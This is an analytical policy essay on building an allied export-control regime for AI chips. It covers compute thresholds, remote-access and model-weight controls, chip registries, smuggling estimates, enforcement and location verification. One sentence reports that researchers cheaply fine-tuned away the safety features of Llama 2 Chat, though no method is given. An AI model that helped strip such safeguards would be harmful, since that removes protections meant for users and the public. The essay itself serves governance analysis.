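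The allies mostly lack an equivalent of the Entity List, and none has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. A Japanese case shows why the second gap matters. In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licenses for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, beyond the reach of the controls, and legally kept supplying their customers. Companies in a chip regime could likewise move production to a country outside it, unless the members extended their controls to goods made abroad with their technology.

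Legal limits on export controls can be less firm than the texts suggest. Allied officials told Allen and Goldston that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing powers for restrictions they had previously thought would need new legislation. Allen and Goldston conclude that controls also require capacity and political will, and they attribute much of the allies' slowness to a lack of both. The delay gave China time to buy more equipment. Japan and the Netherlands announced their chipmaking equipment controls in March 2023 but didn't start enforcing them until July and September. China imported $5 billion of this equipment that June and July, much of it from those two countries, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

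### Keeping the thresholds current

Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to review computing thresholds at least once a year. A review should cover the thresholds themselves, the methods for detecting violations, and whether the controls are achieving their purpose. A fixed threshold can become too loose as new products appear that it doesn't cover, or too strict once the product it restricts is freely available elsewhere. Wassenaar's plenary meets yearly and could in principle keep to that schedule, but its process can take up to three years per item, which is too slow. A chip regime would probably need to let a technical committee adjust thresholds between meetings, with governments voting only on new categories.

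Updating the list also means removing outdated entries, which take up licensing officers' time, but governments have less incentive to remove entries than to add them. In *Optimizing Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, Reinsch, Denamiel and Meyers propose both expanding controls on the most advanced technologies and reviewing goods already on the American list.

Sastry and colleagues also recommend excluding consumer-scale computing from controls. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of any kind, so a control limited to them would affect very few buyers. The American rules similarly exempt chips not meant for data centers, but only up to a performance score of 4,800. This distinction may stop working because gaming processors keep getting faster and a determined developer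 could link many together, with some loss of performance.

### What a list of chips does not cover

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, by renting time on one in a Malaysian or Brazilian data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in November 2026 with an end-use control, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

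"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, as Morrison Foerster explains. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so 758 of them would exceed the threshold. Data centers networked to work as a unit count together, so an operator can't avoid the control by spreading a large customer across several small sites. The control also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

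Most allies would struggle to copy this rule because their end-use controls cover only weapons of mass destruction and military applications, not the training of commercial AI models. It is also unclear whether they should copy all of it. A cloud company can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, as Sastry and colleagues note, but a government cannot recall a chip it has allowed to be sold. Supervised renting might therefore give a regime more control than a ban that encourages Chinese firms to buy domestic chips.

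Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are harder still to control because anyone who has them can copy them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It never enforced the rule that contained this control, and removed the control in November 2026. The control did not apply to models already released for download. Further training can also change a released model cheaply. Researchers used it to remove the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one processor and about $200. A group of chip suppliers could not withdraw a published model, and some of the strongest published models come from Chinese companies that the regime would be trying to restrain.

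Better algorithms weaken the list more gradually, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. As an illustration, if the requirement halved every year, a capability that took 8,000 chips when a government first proposed a control would take 1,000 by the end of a three-year list change. Specialized systems may need little compute from the start. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4.

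The controls would still have some use, because the same improvements also help those with the most chips build more capable systems. Restricting chips can keep a rival some distance behind the leaders for as long as larger training runs keep producing better systems. But it cannot permanently block access to any particular capability, so a regime aimed at a specific danger, such as AI help with designing pathogens, would need other safeguards in place before the required compute became widely available.

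## How transfers would be checked and breaches punished

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has no inspectors and relies on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under IAEA safeguards, a country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare their findings with the country's records. NSG members supply reactors and fuel only to countries that accept these safeguards on all their nuclear activities, with exceptions for India and the five recognized nuclear powers. Wassenaar has no comparable system, and its members only report to one another. Both regimes leave it to national authorities to punish breaches.

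A chip regime copied from either model would list controlled goods but have no independent way to check whether they stayed where they were sent. The most developed idea for checking this is a chip registry, a shared record of who holds which AI chips, updated at each transfer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes one as an option for governments.

### Following a shipment through the registry

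The manufacturer would give each AI chip a unique identifier at the factory. One possibility is a physically unclonable function, which uses tiny accidental differences between chips as a fingerprint. Engineers still have to work out how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip. Every producer, seller and reseller would then report each transfer to a ledger. Auditors would compare the ledger with the chips present, and the record would show who was liable for any missing chips.

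A chip factory could leave some of its chips out of the ledger. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips" and think them unlikely, because so few factories can make advanced chips. To detect them, governments could put instruments on the production line or look for undeclared purchases of materials.

The sale to the cloud company is a weaker point, because the ledger can record it accurately without revealing that the buyer is a front. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore entity. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without needing a license. A registry would have recorded these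 purchases correctly, and might also have prompted questions about how such a small company was acquiring so many chips.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. A shared ledger would help by letting regulators see every seller's deliveries to the same buyer. The ledger would also have to cover domestic sales. McGuire notes that American rules allow companies to sell AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States without a license, and that one such firm may have supplied Megaspeed.

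The data center is the last place where the record can fail. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A registry would have given the auditors a list of identifiers to check, but someone independent would still have had to inspect the chips in person.

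CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use its existing powers to require notice of every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip. As a simpler first step, all members could require these notices and pool them, which would give them most of a registry without a new body to run it.

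Sastry and colleagues worry about how a corrupt or oppressive government might use such records, and want the privacy questions answered before anyone builds a registry. Limiting the registry to data-center chips would leave out most individuals. Commercial secrets are harder to protect. They warn that, under a related plan for reporting large training runs, the regulator's files would attract spies, and staff who left for a competitor or another country could take valuable knowledge with them. A multilateral ledger would add to the problem by showing each government who buys from its rivals' firms. Members could reduce this risk by keeping separate national ledgers and answering one another's queries about particular chips.

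### Can chips be accounted for like uranium?

An appendix to the same paper compares compute to uranium, and the comparison works well for bookkeeping. Few plants can enrich uranium and few can make advanced chips, so in both cases the accounts can begin at a small number of sites. Chips are easier to count. Uranium passes through a plant as gas, powder and metal, and some sticks to the pipes, so the records never balance exactly.

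Inspectors could also tolerate more error in tracking chips than in tracking nuclear material. The IAEA's benchmark for the amount that could make a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so a small discrepancy can be alarming. A few dozen missing AI chips would not be enough to train a leading model, and the American rule on remote access does not cover quantities that small.

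The analogy with uranium is much weaker at the border. Port detectors can sometimes pick up uranium's radiation, although shielding can hide it. AI chips emit no such radiation, and a customs officer cannot easily tell a crate of controlled servers from a crate of ordinary ones without opening it, so border checks depend heavily on paperwork.

Large numbers of installed chips need a lot of electricity. Grunewald cites a Bangkok firm that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, in a country that has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A regulator could compare an order's power needs with the available capacity before approving it. Satellite images are less useful for this check, because most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware and look similar from above.

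### How many chips have reached China

CNAS (2023) forecast a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 AI chips into China in 2024. It presented its estimates mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was at least plausible. Two years later, CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 was about 140,000, eleven times the earlier figure.

The later CNAS estimate comes from a simulation of two routes, one through small resellers and one through cloud companies acting as fronts. For each route, the researchers multiplied quantities such as the number of sellers and the chips each sold in a year. They took the inputs from news reports where they could, and ran the model many times with different values because all the inputs were uncertain. The results ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

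Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made two estimates, one from diversion and one from resale. For the first, it added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, discounted them for error, and scaled up the result, assuming that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the total. For the second, it estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold. It then combined the two results and compared them with those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Some of the figures are in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its computing power.

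| Estimate | Period and unit | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024, chips | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024, chips | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025, H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025, H100-equivalents | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on CNAS's method. The detection rate is also largely a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent possible, and the diversion total varies eightfold across that range.

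There is firmer evidence that smuggling is large. Public allegations alone cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, although courts have not ruled on most of them. In the biggest case, American prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers. They explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total. But McGuire observes that Nvidia's chief executive did not say how many chips had been diverted in his Senate testimony on December 3, 2026.

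Epoch AI's median estimate of the leak would be about a third of China's computing power but only 3 percent of the world's. The leak was easy to overlook, perhaps because it is small compared with Nvidia's sales, but it is large compared with the computing power the controls were meant to deny China.

### Who does the checking

BIS conducts end-use checks by visiting some foreign buyers before it grants a license and some after the goods arrive. An audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general (OIG 2026) found that officers carry out post-arrival checks on less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. A month earlier, the OIG's audit of controls on Russia and Belarus had found weaknesses in how BIS picks risky shipments, records the results and follows up on violations.

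BIS has a very small enforcement staff for the job. In 2025 CNAS counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, with a single officer covering Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. At home, its enforcement arm had 247 positions in fiscal 2024 to cover every kind of controlled good, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). The enforcement budget was $55 million, and CNAS estimates that smugglers made more than twice that from three reported cases.

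The administration has asked for more officers abroad. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported a plan to raise the number from 12 to 30, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* says the following year's request was for 40 more. Even if Congress pays for all of them, they will have many countries and products to cover. Borrowing other staff can create conflicts of interest. A GAO review of firearms exports found that the Commerce employees who carry out some end-use checks also promote American exports, and might have to inspect a distributor they had earlier introduced to an American seller.

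A regime could probably help soonest with checking transfers. If members accepted one another's inspections, a Japanese officer in Bangkok could check a shipment on behalf of the United States, and a buyer that failed one member's inspection would fail for all of them. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the US government certify chip distributors, require preapproved shipping companies and replace paper documents with digital waybills. These US measures would cover more trade if members recognized one another's certificates.

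Members could also compare customs records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs data often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one country recording where goods were made and the other where they were sent, so the gap is a lead for investigators, not proof of smuggling. Still, the gap suggests that a regime of five producer countries would need Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to cooperate on enforcement, even if they had no vote on the control list.

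### Asking the chip where it is

Location verification would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. In the ping-based version, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

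Pings work well for confirming that a chip is where it should be. They are less useful when a chip doesn't respond, because it may be in China or just switched off. An inspector would have to find out which, so pings would reduce the number of chips to inspect but not replace inspections. CNAS suggests that BIS make periodic proof of location a condition of export licenses, which would at least require the owner to explain why a chip hadn't responded.

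In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require this kind of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. By November, senators were considering three chip security bills, including this one, for the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December.

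Even if the act passes, it might not lead the Commerce Department to require pings. The committee's version gives the department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since a buyer who knows the date can prepare.

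Because Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, an American law alone would cover most of the market. Allied governments might still object to an American agency tracking the chips in their data centers. Members of a regime could address that objection by holding the location data jointly, or by each verifying the chips on their own territory.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the problem of punishment

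The Toshiba-Kongsberg case shows how much CoCom's enforcement depended on luck and on American pressure. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold milling machines to the Soviet Union, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied their computer controls. An employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to CoCom about the sale in December 1985, but the case became famous only in 1987. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied the allegation, and the ministry reported that it had found no violation. It reopened the matter only after the United States pressed it.

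A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, a trivial sum for such a company, and gave two employees suspended sentences. The US Congress imposed a heavier penalty in 1988, when it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and, with some exceptions, stopped the US government from buying from their parent companies. CoCom itself punished nobody. Japan tightened its export law, but the Soviets had already had the machines for years.

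The case supports CNAS's proposal to reward whistleblowers, modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The case is also a reason to let someone other than the exporter's own government investigate, because that government may prefer not to find anything.

The obvious penalty for a chip regime is loss of access to chips. If all suppliers applied it together, it would hurt a real cloud company, which has to keep buying new chips to stay competitive. A shell company has no future business to lose, so the distributors and server makers that supply it have to face the penalty too. CNAS points out that American exporters currently face criminal penalties only for willful violations, which gives them little reason to look closely at a customer. BIS can fine a company without proving that it knew of the violation,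 but is reportedly reluctant to do so.

Punishing a major supplier would be much harder. Congress could shut out Toshiba Machine because American factories could buy machine tools elsewhere. If ASML or TSMC broke the rules, a boycott would leave the other members without lithography machines or advanced chips. The regime would have to rely on fines and on prosecution by the company's own government, much as CoCom did.

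### How far inspection could go

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global system able to halt the training of dangerous AI models. This would be much stronger than Wassenaar-style coordination, though the paper takes Wassenaar as one precedent, alongside the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The system would have three functions, which the paper compares to parts of a tax system. Governance sets the rules, like a tax code. Enforcement applies them, partly in advance, as when an employer withholds tax from wages. Verification checks compliance afterwards, like an audit. The system would include a registry, export controls, and chips built to block computations above a set limit.

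The paper's argument that the parts need one another is sound, and it also applies to a modest regime. Auditors need a clear rule to check against, and people are more likely to quietly evade a rule if nobody audits it. But a limit on training is far harder to verify than a limit on exports. One ceiling the paper mentions is 10²⁵ operations for a training run. A thousand H100s at full theoretical speed would reach it in about four months, and real training runs are slower. Inspectors would therefore have to watch fairly small sites for long periods and know what the chips were computing as well as where they were.

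A global cap would also bind the countries that founded it. The proposals from Wolf, Weinstein and CSIS restrict what other countries can buy but leave American and allied companies free to train whatever they like. A cap would put inspectors inside those companies' data centers, close to their most valuable secrets, and China would have to accept the same. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will for this exists. Trying to negotiate binding inspection first could easily delay the simpler measures by years.

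The NSG's condition of sale offers a more practical model. Members could refuse to license large chip orders unless the buyer agreed to short-notice inspections by officials rather than the seller. This would require neither a treaty nor inspections of members' own laboratories. Inspectors would still have little chance of recovering chips that had already entered China, so inspections would have to start soon after delivery.
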